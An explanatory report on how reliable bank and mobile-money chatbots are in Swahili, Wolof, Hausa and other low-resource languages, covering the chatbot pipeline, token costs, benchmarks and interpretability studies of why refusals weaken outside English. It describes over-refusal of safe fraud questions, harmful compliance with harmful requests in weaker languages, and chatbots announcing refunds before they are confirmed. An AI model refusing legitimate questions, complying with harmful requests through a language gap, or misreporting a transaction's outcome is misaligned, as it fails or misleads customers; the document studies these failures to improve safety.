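# Reliability of financial service chatbots in African and other low-resource languages

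## How a financial chatbot answers a customer, and what makes a language low-resource

A financial service chatbot is a program that answers customers of a bank, telecom operator or payment company by text or voice. It explains fees and rules, helps with a blocked card or a missing payment, and sometimes moves money. Older chatbots follow a script, while newer ones use a large language model, a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. This lets them write replies to questions nobody prepared for. Most popular models learn mainly from English text.

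Many African customers write and speak Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba or Wolof, often mixed with English or French, and providers have begun to build language models into the services these customers use. *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (Lecorvé, Charlet and colleagues, 2026) describes models that the telecom group Orange adapted to Wolof, the main common language of Senegal. Orange is now testing them in internal customer-care pilots, with a target customer base of several million. A chatbot in these services is reliable if it answers correctly and refuses only what it should, and if a human agent takes over where it fails.

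### Mobile money

Much of this customer service concerns mobile money, an account that customers use by phone and that a phone operator or similar provider holds for them. These customers often have no bank account. The GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body, excludes banks' own apps and counts a service as mobile money only if people without bank accounts can use it and it has agents, which are physical points outside bank branches where customers deposit and withdraw cash.

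According to Storchi (2026) in *The State of the Industry Report on Mobile Money 2026*, there were 2.3 billion registered mobile money accounts in 2025. Customers used 593 million of them in a given month, and transactions for the year totaled $2.1 trillion. Africa had 347 million of the monthly active accounts and about two thirds of the transaction value. The average transaction was $16.90. Almost 190 million adults in low- and middle-income countries had mobile money as their only formal financial account in 2024.

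Customers often send money to the wrong number. Reversal requests on M-PESA, the service that Safaricom runs in Kenya, fell from 12,000 to 4,000 a day, according to TechCabal's *Safaricom's big fix*. Safaricom reduced them by improving the screen that shows the recipient's name before the sender confirms.

A chatbot that explains how to get the money back has to state several conditions correctly, in whatever language the customer asks. Safaricom's *M-PESA Reversal* tells customers to use the app or forward the confirmation message to 456, and promises an update within two hours. For requests made through WhatsApp, it adds that the company will ask the recipient for consent before completing the reversal. If the recipient refuses, the sender has to approach them directly or go to the police, as the company told a customer in People Daily's *Safaricom explains steps to take when wrong-money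 recipient declines MPESA reversal requests* (2026). Automated reversals are available for only 24 hours, and Safaricom cannot recover money that the recipient has already withdrawn, according to People Daily's *M-PESA transactions that are ineligible for reversal by Safaricom*.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose a customer in Nairobi records a voice message saying, "Nimetuma elfu mbili kwa wrong number, naomba reversal" ("I've sent two thousand to a wrong number, I'd like a reversal"). The example is invented, but its mixture of Swahili and English is ordinary. Linguists use the term code-switching for mixing two or more languages in one message or conversation. Not every chatbot has all the stages below, and a single model may handle several of them.

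**Speech recognition** turns the recording into a transcript. Engineers measure its accuracy by word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words the person spoke. If the transcript of the customer's eight words reads "Nimetuma elfu mbili kwa rangi namba naomba", the software has replaced "wrong" with the Swahili word for colour, replaced "number" with "namba", and dropped "reversal". Three errors in eight words give a rate of 37.5%. The rate can exceed 100% because it includes added words. It also counts every error equally, however much the word matters. "Namba" means "number", so that error does no harm, but a transcript that loses only "mbili" has an error rate of 12.5% and changes two thousand shillings to one thousand.

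**Language identification** labels the transcript, or sometimes the audio itself, with a language such as "Swahili". The system uses the label to choose the language of the reply and perhaps the models for the later stages. A single label describes a code-switched message poorly. Even on unmixed text, accuracy is lower for African languages than for others. In the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) reproduce results for three older language models. The best of these correctly identified the language of 80.0% of African-language sentences, compared with 97.9% of sentences in the languages of western, northern and southern Europe. The African average includes many languages far smaller than Swahili, which may lower it, but the sentences came from a translation dataset, and customers' messages are probably harder to identify.

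**Intent classification** sorts the text into one of a fixed list of purposes, here something like "reverse a transfer". The list can be long. *WolBanking77* (Kandji, Precioso and colleagues, 2025) assigns one of 77 intents to each of 9,791 banking queries, which linguists translated from English into Wolof and French.

The usual score is F1, which combines two proportions. Suppose a test set contains 80 reversal requests. The classifier puts that label on 50 messages and is right about 40 of them. Its precision, the share of its labels that are correct, is 40/50 = 0.8. Its recall, the share of the real requests that it found, is 40/80 = 0.5. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

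F1 = 2 × (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 + 0.5) ≈ 0.62

An ordinary average would give 0.65. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower figure, so a classifier cannot get a high F1 by assigning a label very rarely or very often. When there are many intents, researchers often report macro F1, which averages the scores of all intents with equal weight, so a rare request, such as reporting a stolen phone, counts as much as a common one.

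**Retrieval** uses the question to find a few passages in the provider's own rules and help pages. A common method turns the question and every passage into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and picks the closest passages. The assistant at Ryt Bank in Malaysia, described in *Banking Done Right* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025), has a step before retrieval. If a customer who has been asking about saved payees types "How many can I save?", the model first rewrites this as a complete question, because it means little alone. In the Nairobi case, retrieval should find the reversal rules. If those exist only in English, the search has to match a Swahili question to an English page.

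**The written answer** comes from the language model, which receives the customer's message, the conversation so far, the retrieved passages and the system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions from the provider. *OffTopicEval* (2025) includes a system prompt for a fictional assistant called BankHelper. It permits answers on balances, card activation and general questions, rules out financial and tax advice, and requires the model to refer disputes and wire transfers to the official channels. Under those instructions, the chatbot would direct the Nairobi customer to those channels and would not reverse the transfer itself. The model could easily make the mistake of writing that the money will be back within two hours. Safaricom promises only an update in that time, and the update may be that the recipient has refused.

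**The guard model** is a separate model that labels the customer's message or the draft answer as safe or unsafe. It can run before the chatbot answers, after, or both. At Ryt Bank, it runs first and outputs a short record with a yes-or-no safety verdict and the kind of violation. For example, it labels a request for bomb-making instructions as unsafe, under "Violent Crimes".

**Function calling** is a model's ability to trigger an action in another system, such as a balance check or a transfer. The model turns the conversation into a structured instruction, which ordinary software carries out. The developer documentation *Transaction Reversal* describes one such interface, for reversing M-PESA payments to businesses. The required details include the receipt number, the amount and the recipient organisation's code. The Nairobi customer gave no receipt number, so a chatbot using a similar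 interface would have to ask for one. The interface first acknowledges a request and later reports the result to a separate address. A success code at the first step means only that the request was received, so a chatbot that announces a refund at that point does so before the result is known.

**Handoff** passes the conversation from the chatbot to a human agent. It may happen when the customer asks for a person, when the classifier's confidence score is low, or when the rules reserve the case for staff, such as a disputed reversal. The case then enters an agent's queue, preferably with the transcript attached so that the customer does not have to start over.

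Each stage works on what the one before it put out, so an early mistake can travel the whole way.

### Menus, fixed answers and free text

Safaricom's WhatsApp bot, Zuri, handles the same request with hardly any of this. The customer types "Hello", receives a privacy policy and a numbered menu, answers 2 for M-PESA help and then 1 for a reversal, supplies the transaction code, confirms the phone number and enters the M-PESA PIN. A scripted menu bot like this can misstate a rule only if the person who wrote the script did, and the customer's spelling hardly matters. It fails customers who cannot read the options or whose problem is not on the menu.

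An intent-based bot classifies a request written in the customer's own words and sends back an answer that staff wrote beforehand. When it misclassifies a request, the customer tends to get accurate information about something else. The crudest versions look for keywords, so "pay" or "transfer" anywhere in a message triggers a stock reply. A list of English keywords would match nothing in "nimetuma pesa" ("I have sent money").

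A language-model bot composes each answer afresh. It can handle informal requests such as "pay people I owe", an example Chua and colleagues give of a message that their system recognises as a payment. But its errors can be fluent. A courteous Swahili sentence with an invented deadline looks just like one with the right deadline, so a customer who doesn't already know the rule can't spot the error. The provider of a menu bot sets all its limits in advance, whereas a language model learns partly from examples when to turn requests down. Most of those examples are in English, and the model may not apply what it learned equally well in Hausa.

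### Refusing too much, too little, or not at all

Safety tuning is training, done after the main training run, that teaches a model to decline harmful requests and answer safe ones. For a bank, the training examples might include a request to write a fake bank text message asking for the reader's PIN, with a reply that declines, and a question about how to recognise such a message, with a reply that explains how.

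A refusal is the model's explicit decision not to do what the customer asked. If someone asks for a neighbour's account balance, the chatbot correctly refuses by replying that it cannot share another customer's details. Over-refusal is the refusal of a safe request. For example, a customer who wants to avoid fraud asks how fraudsters get PINs, and the chatbot declines to discuss fraud. Harmful compliance is a substantive answer to a request that the model should have refused, such as writing a fake bank message when someone asks for one in Hausa.

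Deflection is an off-target or incoherent answer that neither helps nor refuses, usually because the model did not understand. For example, a customer asks in Wolof how to block an account after a theft and receives instructions for opening one. Deflection makes test results hard to interpret. If a fraudster asks for a fake message in Wolof and gets nonsense back, the answer does no harm, but the safety tuning has not worked, and a model that understood Wolof better might well comply. Azime and colleagues found that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, reliably answered Swahili prompts in Swahili but often failed to answer Fon, Oromo and Bambara prompts in the same language. A low score on that test can mean a refusal, a reply in English or a misunderstanding, and each would need a different fix.

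Human graders who read the language are scarce and slow, so researchers often sort the answers into these categories using a model judge, a language model that grades another model's answers.

A chatbot may refuse a harmless request because its provider has ruled out the topic, as BankHelper's instructions do with tax advice. A tester therefore needs to know the provider's rules before deciding whether a refusal was unwarranted.

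### Many speakers, little text

A low-resource language is one with little digital text or speech to train models on, however many people speak it. *AfriqueLLM* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds up the text in three large web collections for each African language, measured in tokens, which are the words and pieces of words that a model processes. Afrikaans had 5.3 billion tokens and Swahili 2.92 billion, even though Swahili is the most widely spoken indigenous language on the continent. Hausa had 500 million, Yoruba 258 million and Wolof 18 million. The collections may overlap, so the true amounts could be lower.

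Swahili has about 160 times as much text as Wolof, so a good result in Swahili is weak evidence that a chatbot will work well in Wolof. African languages all have little text compared with the large European languages. Azime and colleagues found that Russian makes up 13.3% of FineWeb2, a collection of more than four billion non-English web documents, while all African languages together make up less than 0.5%.

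In *Opportunities and Challenges of Natural Language Processing for Low-Resource Senegalese Languages*, Mbaye, Mbengue and colleagues (2026) adopt an existing definition under which a language can be low-resource because it lacks plain text, labelled examples for a particular task, or auxiliary data. The Orange project was short of the first two. Lecorvé and colleagues put the number of Wolof speakers at 23 million (Kandji and colleagues say only "more than 10 million") but could collect only 13 million tokens of raw Wolof, too little for the further training on plain text that they had tried. They relied largely on English and French material translated into Wolof with Google Translate. All their examples of function calling were in English, as were 98% of their preference data, the pairs of better and worse answers they used to reinforce general good behaviour, including safety. None of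 the preference data were in Wolof.

Written Wolof is also irregular. Mbaye and colleagues explain that few speakers follow the official spelling because Senegal's schools taught only in French for generations. Urban Wolof has also borrowed heavily from French, and some people who went to Quranic schools and do not read French write Wolof in Arabic script. If a model is trained on only one consistent spelling in the Latin alphabet, many customers will write in ways that its training data does not cover.

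Others do not write at all. In Senegal, about 90% of people speak Wolof and 42% of adults cannot read and write, according to figures Kandji and colleagues cite. Traders who cannot use the service in their own language often have someone else check the balance or make the payment, which exposes them to fraud. GSMA's *Money talks* reports similar habits elsewhere. Kenya's mobile-money services run in English and Swahili, the main home languages of only about 30% of the population. Many users memorise the menu numbers without understanding the words. In Somalia and Pakistan, speakers of marginalised languages commonly ask a shopkeeper or a stranger to pay for them.

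A voice chatbot would be more useful to these customers than a text one, but recordings to train one on are scarce. The audio part of WolBanking77, which its makers call the first of its kind in Wolof, contains 4 hours and 17 minutes of recordings and 272 different words. Students at a university in Dakar recorded it by reading prepared sentences from a tablet.

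## Why accuracy and refusals weaken across languages: evidence from inside the models

A model that answers well in English may misread the same question in Wolof, or comply in Hausa with a request that it would refuse in English. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, a systematic review published in August 2026 by Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, looks for the causes of these weaker refusals. They searched three databases, found roughly 1,500 papers and narrowed them to 50 with a keyword filter, a language model and manual checks. The causes they draw from these studies include uneven training text, too few safety examples in the languages themselves, and tokenizers that break words in some languages into fragments. The review does not combine the studies' results to estimate how much each cause matters, and most of the evidence comes from outside Africa.

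### Too little text to learn from

A model learns a word's meaning from the contexts in which the word appears in its training data. Among four African languages, Yu and colleagues counted the most web text in Swahili, followed by Hausa, Yoruba and Wolof. *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) reproduces benchmark figures showing that GPT-4o's average accuracy on three tests of knowledge, inference and arithmetic falls in the same order, from 74.4% in Swahili to 37.0% in Wolof. This is a small sample, and OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's training data, but we would expect this order if the amount of text mattered a great deal.

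Scarce training text also limits what safety tuning can do. Lemofouet and colleagues cite experiments by Shen and colleagues (2024) in which safety tuning mainly helped in languages that were already common in the model's main training data. If a model has a poor grasp of Wolof, safety tuning has little to build on.

### Safety examples mostly in English

Most safety examples are in English, even in Orange's Wolof project, and developers rely on the lesson carrying over.

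*Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (2024) reports that training models on pairs of better and worse English answers also made them less toxic in other languages. The model's ability to match a sentence with its translation predicted how well this worked. But the study tested only high- and medium-resource languages, because its tool for scoring toxicity covered no others. Training on English examples may therefore be enough for Spanish but fail for Wolof, where the model is less likely to match a sentence with its English translation.

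Training a model on a new language can also undo its safety tuning. Lemofouet and colleagues describe work by Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025), who trained safety-tuned models on new languages using only harmless text and found that the models became less safe. A company that adapts a model to a local language would have to retest the model's refusals in the old languages as well as the new one.

### Tokenizers and the "token tax"

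Before a model reads a message, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens. Developers fix the tokenizer's vocabulary in advance from a sample of text. Sequences common in the sample become single tokens, and the tokenizer splits rarer ones into smaller pieces. In the worst case, these pieces are single bytes, the units in which computers store text.

Amharic, one of Ethiopia's main languages, uses the Ge'ez script, and computers store each Ge'ez character as three bytes. The Amharic word for money, ገንዘብ, has four characters, so it takes up 12 bytes. A tokenizer with no tokens longer than one byte for the script would split the word into 12 tokens, while the English word "money" is normally one.

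Somide measured the average number of tokens per word in translations of the same set of about 1,000 sentences. The table below shows the results for OpenAI's GPT-5 tokenizer. The last column shows how many words fit into 128,000 tokens, a common limit on how much text a model can process at once.

| Language | Tokens per word | Multiple of English | Tokens in a 100-word answer | Words in 128,000 tokens |
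|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.22 | 1.00 | 122 | 105,108 |
| Hausa | 1.64 | 1.35 | 164 | 77,821 |
| Wolof | 1.85 | 1.52 | 185 | 69,307 |
| Swahili | 1.87 | 1.54 | 187 | 68,386 |
| Yoruba | 2.26 | 1.85 | 226 | 56,680 |
| Amharic | 8.97 | 7.36 | 897 | 14,272 |

Providers of commercial models charge by the token, and a model writes its answer one token at a time. Somide estimates that a chatbot handling a million queries a month would cost about $183,000 a year in English and $1.35 million in Amharic. The estimate assumes 1,000 words of input and 1,000 words of output per query, far more than most questions about a missing payment would need, so the ratio is more informative than the totals.

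Even the ratio is probably too high, because Somide compares words, and languages need different numbers of words to say the same thing. "I have sent money" is four words in English but two in Swahili ("nimetuma pesa") and two in Amharic ("genzeb likeyalehu"). Multiplying these word counts by the average tokens per word in the table gives about 5 tokens for English, 4 for Swahili and 18 for Amharic. By this measure, Swahili needs no more tokens than English, and Amharic needs less than four times as many instead of about seven. One phrase is weak evidence about a whole language, but a provider should count tokens per message before budgeting.

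The number of extra tokens also depends on the model. Gemma 4, an open model from Google, uses only 3.04 tokens per Amharic word because its vocabulary covers the Ge'ez script better. Developers can also add this coverage to an existing model. *Expanding the Lexicon of Ge'ez Based African Languages* (2026) reports that extending an older multilingual model's vocabulary cut tokens per word by 28% in Amharic and 46% in Tigrinya, which also uses the script.

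It is harder to establish whether fragmented words also make a model less accurate. *The Token Tax* (Lundin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared tokens per word with accuracy on a multiple-choice exam in 16 African languages, fitting a separate line for each combination of ten models and five subjects. Accuracy fell as tokens per word rose in all 50 combinations, and the relationship remained statistically significant in 12 of them after correction for the number of tests. In those 12, each additional token per word was associated with a drop in accuracy of 8 to 18.5 percentage points.

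Somide found no such relationship for GPT-4o across 15 languages (the correlation was 0.04). Wolof, written in Latin script, needs few tokens but has very low accuracy, while Amharic needs by far the most tokens of the 15 and scores near the middle. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, since none of the 12 surviving cases in Lundin and colleagues' work involves GPT-4o. Both studies acknowledge that languages with little training text also tend to be tokenized less efficiently, so comparing languages cannot separate the two causes. That would take an experiment that changed only the tokenizer. For now, it is well established that inefficient tokenization raises costs, but not that it lowers accuracy.

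### How researchers read harmfulness from a model's activity

When a chatbot answers a harmful request in Yoruba, the answer alone does not show whether the model failed to detect the harm or detected it and answered anyway. To find out, researchers examine the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes for each token at each layer. In Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, each list has 3,584 numbers.

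The usual method starts with a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones. Researchers record the activation at the last token of each prompt, at one chosen layer, and average it over each set. Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gives a direction, which they scale to length 1:

direction = (harmful average − harmless average) / length of the difference

To score a new prompt, they multiply each number in its activation by the matching number in the direction and add up the results. A higher score means the activation lies further towards the harmful side.

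Suppose activations had only two numbers, and the averages for English were (5, 2) for harmful prompts and (1, −1) for harmless ones. The difference is (4, 3), its length is 5, and the direction is (0.8, 0.6). The average harmful English prompt then scores 0.8 × 5 + 0.6 × 2 = 5.2, and the average harmless one scores 0.2. Suppose also that the model usually refuses when the score is above 3. A harmful request in Amharic with activation (3, 0.5) scores 2.7, and a harmless one with (0, −1) scores −0.6. The English direction still separates the two Amharic requests, but the harmful one scores just below the level at which the model usually refuses.

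### Does the model miss the harm, or fail to act on it?

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) found roughly this in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*. Earlier researchers had mostly blamed representation, arguing that the model understands the weaker language too poorly to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones internally.

Aziz and colleagues tested three open models, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, in 23 languages. They grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. The ten languages with more than 1% each counted as high-resource, and the six with less than 0.1% each (Swahili, Amharic, Yoruba, Burmese, Khmer and Sinhala) counted as low-resource. They used 572 harmful and 500 harmless prompts in each language. On average, the models refused 87.9% of the harmful prompts in the high-resource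 languages and 43.9% in the low-resource ones, where they also refused 9.8% of the harmless prompts.

The researchers then computed one direction from the ten high-resource languages and used it to score prompts in the others. They measured how well the scores separated harmful from harmless prompts by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most languages scored above 0.85, and even the weakest were far above 0.5, including some in which the model refused fewer than a quarter of the harmful requests. Harmful prompts did score lower on average in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. When the researchers artificially strengthened the signal, refusals recovered in many cases, and the languages with the least text needed the largest boost.

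They also built a repair that uses a small classifier to label prompts as harmful or harmless from the harmfulness score, with a cut-off adjusted on 32 examples of each in the target language. When the classifier labels a prompt harmful, the system strengthens the signal. With this repair, the average gap between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts widened from 34 percentage points to 54.5. Without the target-language examples, the repair still helped Qwen and Gemma but made Llama worse.

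The paper's title is stronger than its results. The classifier had missed 94% of the harmful requests that Gemma still answered after the repair, so harmfulness was hard to detect in those cases. For Qwen, the classifier had caught 68% of the remaining requests, and the model answered them even with the boosted signal. The paper's conclusion is more careful and rules out a complete absence of information about harm as the explanation for many of the failures.

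Other studies of model internals make it plausible that a model could recognise harm without refusing. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) traces both steps in a model that handles English and several Indian languages. The middle layers detect harm in much the same way in every language. The harm directions for English and the Indian languages have a cosine similarity of about 0.90, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The change that produces a refusal comes mostly in later layers, and its cosine similarity to the harm direction never exceeds 0.10. A model can therefore detect harm equally well across languages but still refuse less reliably in some of them.

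Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, also favour the explanation that harmful requests in weaker languages often fail to reach the parts of the model that produce refusals. They identified connections the model uses when refusing requests in both English and other languages, including Swahili, and retrained mainly those, less than 1% of the model. On one test, the share of Gemma-2-9B's Swahili answers that were harmful fell from 14.6% to 2.9%. This result makes the connections a good target for repair, but it doesn't settle the dispute, because the retraining could also have improved the model's recognition of harm.

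### Easy and hard comparisons

The main weakness in the case for action failure is the choice of harmless prompts. Aziz and colleagues' test set contains blatantly harmful requests and everyday instructions. A model could tell these apart by topic or a few alarming words, without detecting the user's intent.

Hard negatives are harmless prompts that closely resemble harmful ones. In banking, an obvious example is a customer asking how fraudsters obtain PINs, which resembles a fraudster asking for help obtaining them. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) tested two open models, one of them the same Qwen2.5-7B, by training a classifier on English activations and applying it to other languages. With hard negatives, the separation between harmful and harmless prompts was worse the fewer resources a language had. This hard-negative result is the more relevant one for a financial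 chatbot because many legitimate questions to a bank concern fraud, theft and passwords.

*Minionese* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the findings. It also found that harmful and harmless requests were less clearly separated in the activations for languages with fewer resources, but researchers could still read harm from the activations in all but the very lowest-resource languages. In most failures, the signal of harm was present but too weak to cause a refusal. In a few, in the languages with the least text, the model did not detect the harm at all. Both explanations probably hold, in different cases. When a request in Swahili or Amharic is blatantly harmful, small models often detect the harm and answer anyway. They may not detect it when the request resembles a legitimate one or the language has hardly any text.

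A developer may need only a few dozen local examples to adjust a threshold if the signal is weak, but would need to train the model further in the language if the signal is missing.

### Is there one refusal direction for all languages?

A refusal direction is a direction in a model's internal activations that makes the model refuse when strengthened. Xinpeng Wang, Mingyang Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, computed such directions in 14 languages. A direction from any language in which the model already refused reliably also controlled refusals in the other languages. Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in the set, and the model did not refuse reliably in it, so it is unclear whether developers could use English to repair refusals in every language.

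Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, testing one model, Qwen2.5-14B. Strengthening the English direction cut harmful answers from 24% to 1% in Belarusian, but only from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. Directions computed from Bashkir or Tajik prompts had no reliable effect on refusals in any language, including Bashkir and Tajik. The English direction is therefore widely useful but not sufficient, and a direction taken from a language in which the model hardly ever refuses is mostly noise. Ivanova translated the prompts by machine and checked them through related languages, so some of the gap between languages may come from poor translation.

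Ivanova also used a silhouette score to measure how distinct the harmful and harmless prompts were. The score is near 0 when two groups overlap and near 1 when they are compact and far apart. English scored 0.356 and Yoruba 0.085. These scores are compatible with the high AUC figures in Aziz and colleagues' work because a silhouette score reflects all the ways in which prompts differ, such as length and topic. AUC here measures how well the two groups are ordered along a single direction, so it can be high even when they overlap heavily overall.

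Wording can also affect how strongly a prompt activates a shared refusal direction. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) compared literal translations of harmful prompts with versions adapted to local culture in Hausa, Twi, Amharic and Swahili. Within each language, the two kinds of prompt produced almost the same refusal direction, but at some layers they activated it to different degrees. Safety tests that rely on translated English prompts could therefore be a poor guide to how a model responds to requests as local people would phrase them.

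### Refusal centroid drift

Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, proposes a related hypothesis for African languages. Safety tuning may tie refusal to a region of the model's internal space that English prompts occupy, and prompts in languages such as Hausa or Igala may land too far from that region to trigger a refusal. Faruna calls this "refusal centroid drift", a centroid being the centre of a cluster of points.

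The first measure of drift did not involve the model's internals. It compared refusal rates in the commercial model Gemini 2.5 Flash, using 14 prompts per language:

drift = 1 − (refusal rate in the language / refusal rate in English)

With refusal rates of about 35% in Igala and 90% in English, the formula gives 0.61. Faruna reports 0.55, which is the difference between the two rates, and the figures for the other languages follow the same pattern. Both numbers measure the drop in refusals, so neither can explain it.

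In a second paper, *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), Faruna redefined drift as 1 minus the cosine similarity between the average activations for harmful prompts in English and in the other language. This does measure the inside of a model, Llama-3-8B, but the results do not fit the hypothesis well. Arabic had a drift of 0.90, and the model refused 90% of harmful Arabic prompts. Yoruba had a similar drift, 0.95, but a refusal rate of 14%. Igala's drift was much lower, at 0.55, yet its refusal rate was only 16%. One likely reason is that the measure leaves out harmless prompts, so the drift for Yoruba partly reflects differences between Yoruba and English text in general, whether or not the text is harmful.

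Drift is therefore a reasonable name for a suspected problem, but neither version of the number should be used as a safety score. Lemofouet and colleagues list Faruna's first paper among the few safety benchmarks for African languages. Their review doesn't include Aziz and colleagues' paper, and it tends to favour weak representation as the explanation.

### From small open models to commercial chatbots

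Nearly all the internal evidence comes from open models with between 7 and 14 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Even among these models, results vary widely. In the low-resource languages, Gemma-2-9B refused 70.3% of the harmful prompts in Aziz and colleagues' study, while Qwen2.5-7B refused 28.8%. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) found that safety signals were concentrated in the late layers of all three models it examined, but that their order and organisation differed between models. A finding about one open model is therefore weak evidence about another, and weaker still about a newer and probably much larger commercial model.

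A model's size may affect how it fails as well as how often. When Faruna strengthened the refusal signal in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, most apparent refusals were statements that the model was unsure of the language. In a model with 70 billion parameters, a manual check found that 92% of the Yoruba refusals were genuine, though only one person did the labelling. *AfriGuard* (2026) warns that tests can also mistake such statements for refusals, which can make a model look safer than it is. More capable models may also have a smaller accuracy gap between English and African languages. In Lundin and colleagues' exam, the average African-language score was 26.4 points below English for GPT-4o and 15.0 points below for o1-preview, an early OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering.

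Outsiders cannot check any of this directly in a closed commercial model, because its owner does not release the activations. They see only the answers, and a harmful answer looks the same whether the model failed to detect the harm or detected it and answered anyway. The finished product also includes the bank's instructions and often a guard model, which may block a harmful request that the main model would have answered, or a harmless one that it would have handled well. A company that runs an open model, as Orange does for Wolof, can record the activations itself. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* did so with a single modest graphics processor.

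## General accuracy tests in African languages

Outsiders can test a commercial model without access to its internals by asking it the same questions in several languages and counting the correct answers. Researchers call a fixed set of such questions a benchmark. The gap between a model's English and Hausa scores roughly measures how much less accurate the model is for Hausa speakers.

### Four benchmarks

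*IrokoBench* (Adelani, Ojo and colleagues, 2024) consists of three English tests that professional translators translated into 17 African languages. The first has 600 pairs of sentences, and the model decides whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The second has 500 multiple-choice questions on elementary mathematics, geography, microeconomics, international law and general facts. The third has 250 school arithmetic problems without answer options. GPT-4o, the best model at the time, averaged 86.9% in English and 59.0% in the African languages. Gemma 2 27B, the best open model, averaged 76.3% in English and 37.1% in the African languages.

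Accuracy varies widely among the languages in these averages. On the microeconomics questions, the closest the benchmark comes to finance, GPT-4o got 98% right in English, 82% in Swahili and 19% in Wolof, which is below the 25% expected from guessing among the four options.

*Uhura* (Bayes, Azime and colleagues, 2024) tests knowledge and truthfulness using two English benchmarks that translators put into Amharic, Hausa, Northern Sotho, Swahili, Yoruba and Zulu. One consists of school science questions. The other, TruthfulQA, has 817 questions based on common misconceptions about health, law, finance and other subjects. GPT-4o's truthfulness score was 80.4% in English and averaged 58.1% in the African languages, while Gemma 2 27B's fell from 73.6% to 43.5%. OpenAI paid for the benchmark, and three of its employees are co-authors.

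The other two benchmarks mostly collect existing tests. AfroBench, by Ojo, Ogundepo and colleagues (2023), covers 64 African languages with 22 datasets. These include all of IrokoBench and the science questions from Uhura, so its results are not independent of theirs. Some of its other material, such as tweets, was originally written in African languages. On a smaller version, with seven tasks in English and 14 African languages, GPT-4o averaged 85.1 in English and 66.0 in the African languages.

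*Where Are We?* (Adebara, Toyin and colleagues, 2025) presents Sahara, the benchmark with nominally the widest coverage, at 517 languages, 16 tasks and 30 datasets. However, all but 45 of the languages have only one dataset each, which usually tests only whether a model can identify the language. The main results don't include English, so they don't show the overall gap between English and African languages. They show that models do better at understanding African languages than at writing them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, classified text with over 80% accuracy in many of the languages, but the text it generated mostly scored below 15 out of 100 on measures of overlap with a human-written version.

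### How the gap has changed

All those scores come from models that their makers have since replaced. Ojo and colleagues later added newer models to the small version of AfroBench, which allows a comparison within three model families:

| Model | English, all tasks | African languages, all tasks | Gap | English, arithmetic | African languages, arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 80.6 | 43.5 | 37.1 | 85.6 | 30.6 |
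| Gemma 3 27B | 79.5 | 52.6 | 26.9 | 87.6 | 47.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 82.6 | 62.8 | 19.8 | 86.8 | 57.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79.7 | 66.5 | 13.2 | 92.8 | 67.5 |
| GPT-4o | 85.1 | 66.0 | 19.1 | 88.8 | 57.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.0 | 67.0 | 14.0 | 82.4 | 59.9 |

The gap narrowed in every family, but not always because the African scores improved. Gemma's African average rose by 9.1 points while its English average hardly changed. Between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, the African average rose by only one point, and the gap narrowed mostly because English scores fell, especially on the multiple-choice knowledge questions (from 88.0% to 71.4%). GPT-4.1 is unlikely to know that much less than GPT-4o. It probably gave some answers in a form that the scoring software did not recognise. Meta's Llama 4 scored 11.2% on the same English questions, far below what guessing would achieve, which also suggests a scoring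 problem.

Progress also depended on the task. GPT-4.1 scored only 3.4 points lower in the African languages than in English when sorting requests by intent, and 4.9 points lower when sorting texts by topic, but it was still 21 points behind on inference between sentences. The gap had almost closed by then for the easiest tasks and the best-supported languages. Azime and colleagues note that Gemini 2.0 sorted texts by topic about as well in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic as in English.

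*Afri-MCQA* (Tonja, Anand and colleagues, 2026) ran two of the IrokoBench tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro and found a further improvement. The model answered 94.0% of the knowledge questions correctly in English and 83.5% in African languages, a gap of 10.5 points, compared with 26.2 for Gemini 1.5 Pro in AfroBench. On inference, the gap was 13.4 points, down from 24.9. The comparison is approximate because the two studies cover partly different languages, and the 15 in *Afri-MCQA* include neither Swahili nor Wolof.

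Model accuracy in Wolof has improved a great deal from a very low start. In October 2026, Lecorvé and colleagues reported scores on the same IrokoBench questions, using a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest on the knowledge questions with 0.57, or about 68% correct. GPT-4o had earlier scored 37.8%. Gemini's result is still about 26 points below the 94.0% that Tonja and colleagues measured in English, a gap more than twice the average for the languages in their study.

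Small open models, which a bank could run on its own machines, have gained much less. In Tonja and colleagues' tests, Gemma 3n 4B, a model small enough for a phone, scored 62.2% on the knowledge questions in English and 37.6% in African languages. Qwen2.5-Omni 7B fell from 81.1% in English to 34.3% in African languages on inference, where random guessing would score 33%.

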